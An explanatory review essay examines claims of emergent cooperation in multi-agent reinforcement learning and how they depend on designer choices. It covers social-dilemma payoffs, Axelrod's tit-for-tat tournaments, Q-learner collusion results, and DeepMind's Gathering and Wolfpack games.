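# Emergent cooperation in multi-agent learning and its dependence on hand-crafted environments

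## What "emergent cooperation" claims and what the designer supplies

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several artificial agents by trial and error in a shared environment, using rewards to guide each agent. Researchers often report that their agents learned to cooperate, return favors or signal to one another without being programmed to do so, and they call such behavior emergent. But the researchers also built the agents' world, set the payoffs, chose the partners and decided which acts count as cooperative. A result may therefore depend more on the environment than on the agents. "Environment" here means everything the designer fixes around the agents: the world, rules, payoffs, observations, episode length and partners.

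### Learning by reward in a shared environment

At any moment the environment is in some state, for example the positions of all the agents and apples on a grid. An agent receives an observation, which may cover the whole state or only the part nearby, and takes an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over an episode, which is one run of the game from start to finish.

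Most algorithms give later rewards less weight. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.99, and about 0.6 percent when γ is 0.95.

When several agents learn at once, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. The simplest approach is to use independent learners, agents that each learn from their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so each agent's environment changes as it adapts. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this non-stationarity among the field's main difficulties, and it often prevents independent learners from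 settling on a stable policy. In self-play, a common training arrangement, an agent's partners are copies of itself, so it experiences only one kind of partner.

### Social dilemmas

The standard setting for studying cooperation is a matrix game: two players choose one action each at the same time, cooperate (C) or defect (D), and a table gives the payoffs. Four numbers describe it. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

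1. R > P: both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Their three standard examples follow, with the row player's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| D | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

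| Chicken | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| D | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag hunt | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator (greed) and 1 instead of 0 against a defector (fear). Each player therefore has reason to defect whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Chicken involves only greed, since a player facing a defector does better to give way. In the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too, so the only obstacle is fear that the other will defect. Cooperation between learners is therefore much less surprising in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

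Repeating the game changes the players' incentives, because a player who defects now can lose the others' cooperation later. When cooperating takes a long series of actions instead of a single choice, Leibo and colleagues apply the same inequalities to the long-run payoffs of whole policies.

### How researchers measure cooperation, reciprocity and communication

Cooperation is easy to define in a repeated matrix game. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) use the fraction of rounds in a 150-round prisoner's dilemma in which both agents cooperate. In a grid world, no action is labeled "cooperate" or "defect", so researchers must choose some feature of behavior to measure. Leibo and colleagues suggest classifying a policy as cooperative if its aggressiveness is below one threshold, defecting if it is above a second, higher threshold,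 and neither if it falls between them. Other researchers use the group's total reward, how evenly the agents share it, or how late in the episode rewards still arrive, which is a sign that the agents haven't exhausted the resource. Du and colleagues reviewed these practices and found "little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness".

An agent reciprocates when its cooperation depends on how its partner has behaved, and researchers can't detect this from a cooperation score alone. An agent that always cooperates and an agent that copies its partner's last move get identical scores against a cooperator. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what each agent does after its partner defects, usually by pairing it with partners whose behavior is fixed.

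Du and colleagues describe two measures of communication that are easy to confuse. The first is how consistently an agent sends a given symbol before it takes a given action, which can be high even when the other agent ignores the symbol. The second is how much the symbol reveals about what the other agent does next.

Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Certifying cooperation* that researchers call a task cooperative because its agents share a reward, whether or not the agents ever help each other. They propose a stricter usage, in which cooperation means that one agent acts so as to enable another to continue toward the goal, and an observer can check this in the record of play.

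### What "emergent" adds

Cooperation is called emergent when nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies independent learners because no central controller guides their training and nothing enforces cooperation, so any coordination that appears is spontaneous. But the payoffs or the map, which are not part of the learning algorithm, may still push the agents toward cooperation.

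Altmann and colleagues list "emergent cooperation" among their keywords, but their method is a borderline case. Their agents exchange messages about their rewards and use the differences to adjust the rewards they learn from. If one agent keeps exploiting another in the prisoner's dilemma, the adjustment swaps the temptation payoff (T) and the sucker's payoff (S), so the exploiter learns from S and the victim from T. Cooperating is then better against both a cooperator (R > S) and a defector (T > P). No rule requires the agents to cooperate, but the game they learn from is no longer a dilemma. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this and describe it as ordinary reward design.

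The word can also describe behavior that involves little cooperation. In *Quantum Frog* (2026), two agents steer frogs through traffic and succeed when both get across. The "emergent cooperation" consisted of both frogs rushing forward at once, and a single frog learns to do the same on its own. In light traffic, jointly trained agents beat independent learners by 32 to 34 percentage points. But with one car on the road, the best independent run succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for joint training, so joint training mainly made learning more reliable.

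### The designer's choices

Nine choices recur in reports of emergent cooperation, and any of them can produce the behavior or prevent it.

| Choice | Its bearing on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | Set whether greed and fear are present, and how strong they are |
| Scarcity | Plenty removes the reason to fight over a resource |
| Map | Determines whether one agent can finish the task alone |
| Episode length | In a known last round, defection has no later cost |
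| Observations | Limit what an agent can know about its partner and respond to |
| Actions | An agent with no means of harming or free-riding cannot defect in that way |
| Partners | Defection is costly against partners who retaliate and free against those who do not |
| Added rewards | Can make cooperation pay directly |
| Measure | Determines which behavior gets the name "cooperation" |

The absolute size of the payoffs also matters, even though the inequalities that define the dilemma depend only on how the payoffs compare. Altmann and colleagues examine an earlier method in which agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value x. The method removes both greed and fear only if x is at least as large as P − S and (T − R)/3. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma (R = −1, P = −2, T = 0, S = −3), the larger of these is 1, which is also the commonly used token value. Doubling every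 payoff preserves the inequalities but raises the required token value to 2, so a token worth 1 no longer removes both greed and fear.

Partners and observations together account for one of the more striking recent results. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against fixed policies. Each fixed policy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, with one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms.

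The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time. The learners ended in mutual defection when the fixed policies were removed from the pool, and also when the fixed policies stayed but the partner's identity was revealed at the start of each episode. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that must work out whom it is facing learns to adapt within the episode. An adaptive agent is open to pressure from its partner, and two agents that press each other drift toward cooperation. The designers also chose the episode length, which matters because in a game with a known last round, a perfect reasoner would defect in that round, hence also in the one before, and so on back to the start. The researchers treat 100 rounds as long enough that networks of this size behave as if the game had no end.

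The discount factor is a setting of the learner, not the world, but it deserves the same suspicion. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), giving more weight to the future promotes cooperation. In both of Leibo and colleagues' grid games, however, agents that did so defected more readily. In one game, this is probably because attacking a rival brings rewards only later, once the rival is out of the way.

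### Three claims of rising strength

"The agents learned to cooperate" can mean at least three things.

A claim of emergent cooperation can mean that the behavior occurs in the environment tested. Showing this takes repeated training runs from different random starts, because learning does not always end in the same place. For example, when Weis and colleagues paired agents that had first learned to exploit others, agents trained with one of the two algorithms moved toward cooperation and then, in some runs, fell back into defection. Researchers also need a measure that picks out the behavior and, if they name a cause, a comparison run without it.

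A stronger claim is that the behavior holds over a stated range of environments. To support it, researchers have to specify what varies and by how much, and then vary it. Altmann and colleagues do this for the size of rewards. They prove that the incentives their method creates still hold when every agent's rewards are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, and they test four patterns of change with 20 training runs each. They also acknowledge a limit to this range, since agents that lie about their rewards could undermine the scheme.

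The strongest claim is that the agent has a capacity for cooperation that it carries to new partners and new environments. Supporting it requires tests that use partners and environments held out of training and that an agent without this capacity would fail. An experiment by Molinghen and colleagues illustrates why the last condition matters. Their agents cross a grid of deadly colored laser beams to reach exits, and an agent can stand in a beam of its own color to shield a teammate. The researchers used a logical solver to determine whether the team could win each layout without such help, then trained five algorithms and tested them on unseen layouts. The rate at which the whole team got out reached 0.788 where help was optional but never exceeded 0.004 where it was necessary. Without the solver, the 0.788 could easily be mistaken for evidence that cooperation transfers to new layouts,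 when the agents had mostly transferred their skill at finding their own exits.

This problem arises throughout AI evaluation. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a test score never directly measures a capability, and that reading it as if it did assumes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, object to using results on exam questions to support claims about general reasoning. A high cooperation rate in one game is similarly indirect evidence of a cooperative disposition.

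### What simple environments are good for

Small artificial worlds are still useful. A model with few parts lets researchers change one of them and see what follows, as Weis and colleagues did with their pool of partners, and it takes little enough computation to run many times. Du and colleagues argue that a simple account of how cooperation arises is preferable to a complicated one if it is sufficient. Leibo and colleagues agree, and defend their more elaborate games only on the ground that these lead to different conclusions than a payoff table does.

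Earlier methods obtained cooperation by giving agents an explicit model of how their partners learn, or by dividing them into fast and slow learners. Weis and colleagues produced cooperation in one game without either device, which is enough to prove that neither is necessary. Their result doesn't show how often ordinary training will lead to cooperation elsewhere. They suggest that their findings offer "a scalable and computationally efficient path" to cooperation among systems like today's large language models, which is a reasonable conjecture from small networks in a single game.

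### Why the strongest claim matters for safety

Developers are deploying AI agents in settings where they meet other agents with competing goals. The developer no longer picks the partners or sets the payoffs there, so a result that depends on either gives little assurance. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a similar standard to other safety-relevant properties, including whether a test can distinguish the property of interest from similar ones. The property most easily confused with cooperation is competent self-interest in an environment that happens to reward helping. The two look alike until the payoffs or the partners change. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, cooperation ended after a small change that let the agents know from the start whom they were dealing with. Deployed agents will often know this too, from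 a name or an account.

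## Reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game Weis and colleagues used, is the standard setting for studying reciprocity. Two players face the same payoff table round after round and see each other's past moves. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Its performance depends heavily on the payoffs, the length of play and the opponents.

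### Why future rounds can sustain cooperation

A player using tit-for-tat retaliates in the round after a defection, and the discount factor γ determines whether the defector's resulting loss outweighs the immediate gain. The discount factor can also represent the probability that another round follows.

Take R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who always defects gets 4 once and 1 ever after, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). A player who alternates, starting with a defection, gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, worth 4/(1 − γ²). Comparing these totals gives two conditions:

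- Cooperating does at least as well as constant defection when γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).
- Cooperating does at least as well as alternating when γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Both thresholds are 1/3 here. No other plan needs checking, because tit-for-tat is always about to either cooperate or defect, and some best plan always gives the same reply in each of those two situations.

If T rises to 5, the thresholds become 1/2 and 2/3. The table shows the totals at γ = 0.6.

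| Plan against tit-for-tat | T = 4 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Always defect | 5.50 | 6.50 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 6.25 | 7.81 |

Against tit-for-tat, a player gains nothing by departing from cooperation when the temptation payoff T is 4, but at the same discount factor gains by alternating between defection and cooperation when T is 5. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas.

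Even where tit-for-tat is stable, players may never arrive at it. Constant defection is stable too, since the best reply to someone who always defects is to defect. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that the folk theorem makes this problem general. The theorem states that in a long enough game, an equilibrium can produce nearly any payoffs that leave each player no worse off than they could guarantee themselves. It does not predict which equilibrium a population will reach.

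### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, presented the first tournament as a "primer" on playing the game effectively. Specialists submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The program with the most total points won. Constant mutual cooperation would earn each program 600 points per match, and constant mutual defection would earn each 200. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won with an average of 504 points per match.

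Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs whose authors had received a detailed analysis of the first. The payoffs and scoring stayed the same, but players no longer knew when a match would end. Axelrod drew the lengths in advance from a distribution in which each round had a 0.346 percent chance of being the last. That corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.997, far above the 2/3 that these payoffs require.

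Axelrod later attributed tit for tat's "robust success" to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear", where nice means never defecting first. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that reciprocity can start among defectors, resist invasion once established, and "thrive while interacting with a wide range of other strategies".

### How the design affected the winner

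Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, applied different rules for picking a winner to the published scores of the first tournament. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author, is not the Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0 percent of these tournaments. Two other programs, labeled T&C and S&R, won 30.0 and 24.8 percent.

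The score table suggests that their advantage came from defecting at the end of matches. T&C beat tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, the exact result if both cooperate for 198 rounds and T&C defects in the last two. S&R's match against tit-for-tat ended with the same score. Everyone knew that matches lasted 200 rounds, so a program could defect at the end without suffering much retaliation. Those few points decided finals between programs that otherwise cooperated. One final ended 1,796 to 1,795. The format changed the winner, but often by a tiny margin that depended on the known length of play.

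The choice of entrants mattered more. Axelrod had already noticed that two programs, by Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined the order of the eight nice programs at the top. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of them, while the third-placed program scored only 158 and 433. Removing Graaskamp's program alone from the score table would have put T&C first, with an average of 514 points to tit-for-tat's 498.

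Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored. Tit-for-tat came last, with no wins, because it never defects more often than its opponent. The program ranked eleventh on points had the most wins, with 12. This is a weaker objection to Axelrod's conclusion, because a program that always defects can never be outscored in a match, so counting wins favors behavior that leaves both players with low scores. But it does confirm that "effective" in these tournaments meant scoring a high total against a particular set of opponents.

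The closest thing to a reply came a decade later, in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). The researchers restored the surviving Fortran code of the 63 programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won 31 percent. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one, though chance could have produced another winner. Tit-for-tat also won more often than any other original program when the researchers added as many as four newer strategies.

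Larger changes did dislodge tit-for-tat. When each move had a 1 percent chance of being flipped by accident, it finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Accidents hurt tit-for-tat because two players using it respond to a single mistaken defection with endless retaliation. In a tournament of 272 strategies without such errors, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the originals, in 16th place, and automated training had produced most of the strategies above it. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar tournament with 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit-for-tat never won.

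Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field was "especially favorable" to tit-for-tat. The programs in it cooperated in 75 percent of moves on average, partly because many authors knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. The 1981 claim about a wide range of strategies holds for fields like that one, but tit-for-tat has much less support as general advice on how to play.

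### What independent learners do

People wrote the tournament programs. Independent reinforcement learners have to find a strategy from their own rewards, and many of the studies use Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward it expects from taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in situation s′, it updates the entry it has just used:

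Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes explores by trying the other.

For a learner without memory, every round is the same situation, so it has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It can't reciprocate because its move can't depend on what its partner did before, so its partner doesn't lose any future cooperation by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium.

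Learners can nevertheless look cooperative for a long time. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, paired two memoryless learners on Axelrod's payoffs, with a discount factor of 0.8. In one run, the learners started by cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and soon appeared to settle on mutual cooperation. This lasted about two million steps, then collapsed into a permanent cycle of rising and falling cooperation. The cooperative phase lasted so long because a learner updates only its estimate for the action it takes, so one that nearly always cooperates almost never discovers that defecting earns a higher payoff. When both estimates started high, these long cooperative phases did not occur. An experimenter who stopped the first run after 100,000 steps could easily have reported that cooperation had emerged.

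A learner that remembers one round can respond differently to each of the four combinations of the two players' last moves. This makes reciprocity possible, but two such learners still cannot settle on tit-for-tat. Suppose both play it and one defects by accident. Tit-for-tat requires the other to retaliate, which starts the alternating payoffs of 5 and 0 from the worked example. If the discount factor is above the threshold of 2/3, the other learner would earn more by overlooking the defection.

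Q-learners can settle on a forgiving policy called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) reports that, with little exploration, this policy is an equilibrium only if the discount factor γ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P). This threshold is 1/2 when T = 4. It is 1 with Axelrod's T = 5, so no discount factor below 1 meets the condition.

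Bertrand and colleagues prove that, under restrictive conditions, Q-learners can move from constant defection to Pavlov. The initial estimates have to be optimistic, so that defecting earns less than expected and the learners try cooperating. The learning rate and the exploration rate have to be small. In their experiments, with 100 runs for each combination of settings, no run produced cooperation when the exploration rate was 0.2. Both players also share a single table of estimates, so they switch from defecting to cooperating together and neither has to be the first to cooperate with a defector. The researchers call this assumption the major limitation of their analysis, although they cite earlier simulations in which learners with separate tables still played Pavlov most of the time.

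*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* by Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studies learners with separate tables. Many earlier studies gradually decreased exploration, which can leave learners stuck in whatever they happen to be doing. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), for instance, the outcome of the repeated game depended largely on how fast exploration decreased. Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration constant and measured how much time the learners spent in each pattern of play. They tested 13,680 combinations of settings, each from ten starting points and for 200 million rounds.

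They also derived a rule of thumb for when Pavlov should be more stable than constant defection. With very little exploration it reduces to

γ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P),

and more exploration raises the threshold. For Axelrod's payoffs the right-hand side is 1.5, and for the milder game with T = 4 it is 1, so the rule predicts that cooperation will dominate in neither game, however much the learners value the future. Both games allow tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation if γ is high enough. To make cooperation likely among these learners, a designer would have to make it far more attractive. With T = 4, S = 0, R = 3.6, P = 0.4 and an exploration rate of 0.1, for example, the threshold falls to about 0.31.

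The rule's accuracy depends on what counts as cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up less than half the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would take up at least half. In cases that met the first condition but not the second, the players spent much of their time with one cooperating and the other defecting. The researchers therefore say the rule marks where defection stops dominating, not where full cooperation begins.

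### Learning in a population

Pairs of selfish learners typically end up in mutual defection, which is one reason some researchers build agents that try to influence how their partners learn. Wolfe and Plotkin changed the population instead. They simulated 2,500 learners, each described by its probability p of cooperating after its partner cooperated and its probability q of cooperating after its partner defected. At each step, every learner made the small change to p and q that would most improve its average payoff against the whole population.

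In their version of the game, a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b. Cooperating slightly more benefits the player only if b(p − q) exceeds c, where p and q are the partner's probabilities of cooperating after the player cooperates and after the player defects. The researchers set b = 1 and c = 1/2 and drew the starting policies at random, so the average learner was no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. At first, every learner therefore gained by cooperating less.

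The population ended in constant defection when all learners had the same learning rate, but when the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to slow learners that began with a high probability of returning cooperation and still had it after forgiveness had collapsed throughout the population. Enough of these learners remained to make cooperation profitable again. The researchers also started both kinds of population at generous tit-for-tat and disturbed some of the learners' policies, 500 times for each kind. Every learner went back to returning cooperation almost without fail in all of the trials with varied rates, while none did in any of the trials with equal rates.

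This is a strong result about selfish learning because the learners needed no foresight and no concern for the group. It also relied on a good deal of structure. A learner could change only how reliably it returned cooperation and how readily it forgave, and the random start guaranteed that some partners were highly reciprocal. Small random errors in learning also led a population with equal rates to a similar outcome, but an isolated pair with the same errors still ended in mutual defection.

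### What the "cooperate" button settles in advance

In all of these studies, a designer had already decided which action counted as cooperation. A Q-learner has two numbered actions and would behave identically if someone swapped their names, though language models, which also play this game, receive the names as input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that some writers interpret the game as a choice between selfishness and socially desirable altruism. Economists use the same payoff table for firms that set prices, where the "cooperative" move is to keep prices high. Bertrand and colleagues point out that economists call the result collusion and regard it as harmful, while reinforcement learning researchers usually want it. The payoffs cover only the two players, so they leave out the customers who pay the higher price.

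A matrix game also removes most of the difficulty of cooperating. A single action is a complete cooperative act, so an agent never has to learn how to help, and it can't help partially or too late. The players move at the same time, and afterwards each knows exactly what the other did. In a world where agents move around and gather resources, an agent would have to infer from its partner's movements, which might be only partly visible, whether the partner had defected. Tit-for-tat's rule of copying the other player's last move doesn't help there when that move, such as a step to the left, is neither cooperation nor defection by itself.

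## Gathering and Wolfpack, two games with the same payoff matrix

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues defined the sequential social dilemma, in which cooperation and defection are courses of behavior rather than single actions. They built two grid games to study it. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey, together or alone. Both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

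### From a grid world to a payoff table

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game, the formal name for a shared environment of states, actions and rewards, and two sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, with no policy in both. Let V(X, Y) be the long-run discounted reward that a player with policy X can expect against a player with policy Y. If C is a cooperative policy and D a defecting one, the four payoffs are

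R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D).

The game qualifies if these payoffs meet the four conditions for a social dilemma from at least one starting state. So whether it qualifies depends on how the researcher sorts the policies, as well as on the map and the rewards.

Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs by simulation:

1. Train pairs of agents under different conditions, some of which favor cooperation and some defection.
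2. Label the resulting policies as cooperative or defecting.
3. Draw one policy of each kind for each player, play the four possible pairings for an episode each, and enter the rewards in a two-by-two table.
4. Repeat with new draws until the average in each cell settles.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix. In the experiments, the researchers sorted policies by training environment, although their definition suggests applying a threshold to a measure such as beam use. Policies from environments that produced little aggression went into the cooperative set, and those from environments that produced a lot went into the defecting set.

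Each agent was an independent learner with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every action from what the agent sees. The Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could keep these estimates in a table, but a grid world has far too many possible views for that. An agent saw a colored window of 16 by 21 squares, mostly in front of it, and had eight actions: four moves, two turns, firing the beam and standing still. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The standard network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the standard discount factor was 0.99. Agents first acted entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to 10 percent during training.

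### Apples and a beam

In Gathering, collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a player from the game for a fixed number of steps. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone.

The incentive to attack a rival depends on how long aiming takes, how long the rival is removed, and how fast apples grow. As a simplified example, suppose each player can pick up at most 0.5 apples per step and 0.4 apples grow per step. Two players who share equally get 0.2 each, while a player alone gets 0.4. Removing the rival for 25 steps therefore gains the attacker 25 × 0.2 = 5 apples. If aiming takes 10 steps, the attacker forgoes 10 × 0.2 = 2 apples, which is less than the gain. If removal lasts only 5 steps, the gain falls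 to 1 apple, which is less than the loss. If a whole apple grows per step, each player already collects 0.5 with the rival present, so removing the rival gains nothing.

Leibo and colleagues varied both durations and measured how often agents fired while both agents were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal was long, and less where apples were plentiful and removal was short. Most settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed was present because an aggressive player could remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. Fear was present because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one got no apples, while two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples.

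### Wolves and a capture radius

In Wolfpack, either wolf can capture the prey by touching it. Every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, then receives a reward, which is higher if both wolves are there. The higher reward represents two wolves' better chance of defending the carcass from scavengers. The researchers measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so defection is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone.

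A larger radius and a larger bonus both led to more joint captures. Some agents cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. The effect of the radius is harder to interpret than that of the bonus, because the radius also determines which captures count as joint. With a radius as large as the map, every capture would count as joint, even if the second wolf was far from the prey.

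Wolfpack's payoff matrix could be a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a stag hunt, depending on the radius and the bonus. So the designer could change the kind of dilemma without changing the map or the agents' actions.

### Why larger networks had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
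| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

They explain the last row by which skill is harder to learn. In Gathering, a peaceful agent can collect apples and mostly ignore the other player, but an aggressive one has to track and hit a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter only needs to catch the prey, but a cooperative one also has to coordinate with its partner. A larger network makes it easier to learn the harder skill, which is aggression in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. A payoff matrix can't show this difference because it records only what each policy earns once an agent has learned it.

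Giving future rewards more weight can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it made agents less cooperative in Gathering, probably because an attack there pays off only later. The effect disappeared when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, because removing the rival then gained an agent nothing. The researchers offer no similar explanation for Wolfpack.

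The network result is based on two network sizes. The researchers also compared the games over ranges of settings without matching their four payoffs, so payoff differences may have contributed to the reversal. Still, the result shows that knowing a game is a prisoner's dilemma isn't enough to predict whether more capable learners will cooperate more or less.

### What the authors claimed and what others reported

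Leibo and colleagues present dependence on the environment as their finding. They argue that anyone modeling a real dilemma has to decide whether it is more like Gathering or Wolfpack, because the choice can reverse the conclusion. In their summary for a general audience, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), they also write that a greater capacity for complex strategies "may yield either more or less cooperation".

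Some press coverage reported the effect of network size in only one direction. The news site ScienceAlert wrote that aggression appeared when the team tested more complex agents, and warned of "an all-out war" between AI systems with competing goals. The article describes Wolfpack as a game that rewards cooperation but omits that larger networks cooperated more in it. A reader would conclude that more capable agents are in general more aggressive, which the experiments contradict.

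Loukides (2017), in *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay*, argued that the experiment revealed nothing, since agents will naturally fire if a game lets them. This is a fair reply to anyone shocked that the agents fired at all. But the agents had the beam in every version of Gathering, and how often they used it still depended on the supply of apples and how long it removed a player from the game.

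The general-audience summary overreaches when it describes the trained agents as an approximation to the perfectly rational agent of economics and suggests using such models to test policies for economies and traffic. The trained agents' choices varied with the size of their networks, which would not happen if they were perfectly rational.

### Whether an agent that never fires is cooperating

Counting beam use as defection can make poor aim look like a choice to cooperate. A shot that misses uses up a step and earns nothing, so an agent that never learns to aim will also learn to stop firing. It then gets the same score as an agent that could win a fight but holds back. The researchers' explanation for the effect of network size supports this concern, because it implies that smaller networks fired less where aiming was too hard for them. They also found that when beam use changed during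 training, it almost always rose.

A player in a prisoner's dilemma can choose either action. But if Gathering's "cooperative" policies can't aim, they can't choose to defect, so S is the payoff for losing a fight and the matrix compares two levels of skill.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained groups of independent learners in a related game, set in an orchard where apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never if a patch is bare. The agents could use a beam to remove each other for 25 steps, but at first they found no benefit in it and quickly stopped using it. By about episode 900, they harvested so well that they began to strip the orchard. They learned only after roughly episode 1,500 that removing rivals leaves more apples for themselves, and fighting spread. Stopping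 early would have hidden this later conflict, as with the two Q-learners that cooperated for two million steps.

In that orchard, the fighting also helped the group. Removed agents ate nothing, so the trees could recover, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. With the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable behavior. Beam use is therefore a poor measure of defection in this game, although the beam is nearly the same as in Gathering.

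Later papers reused both the measure and the name. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) counts a player who rarely tags the other as cooperating in Gathering. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) uses the name Gathering for the orchard game. Because apples grow back differently in the two games, a claim about aggression "in Gathering" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which regrowth rule applies.

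An agent can also refrain from firing without trying to cooperate. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) tested a hand-written policy that walks to the nearest apple and never fires, using a ten-player version of Gathering. The policy is perfectly cooperative by the beam measure, but it makes no attempt to share or coordinate. Ten copies together collected 1.29 apples per step, compared with 4.59 for the best policies in the study, and divided them much less evenly.

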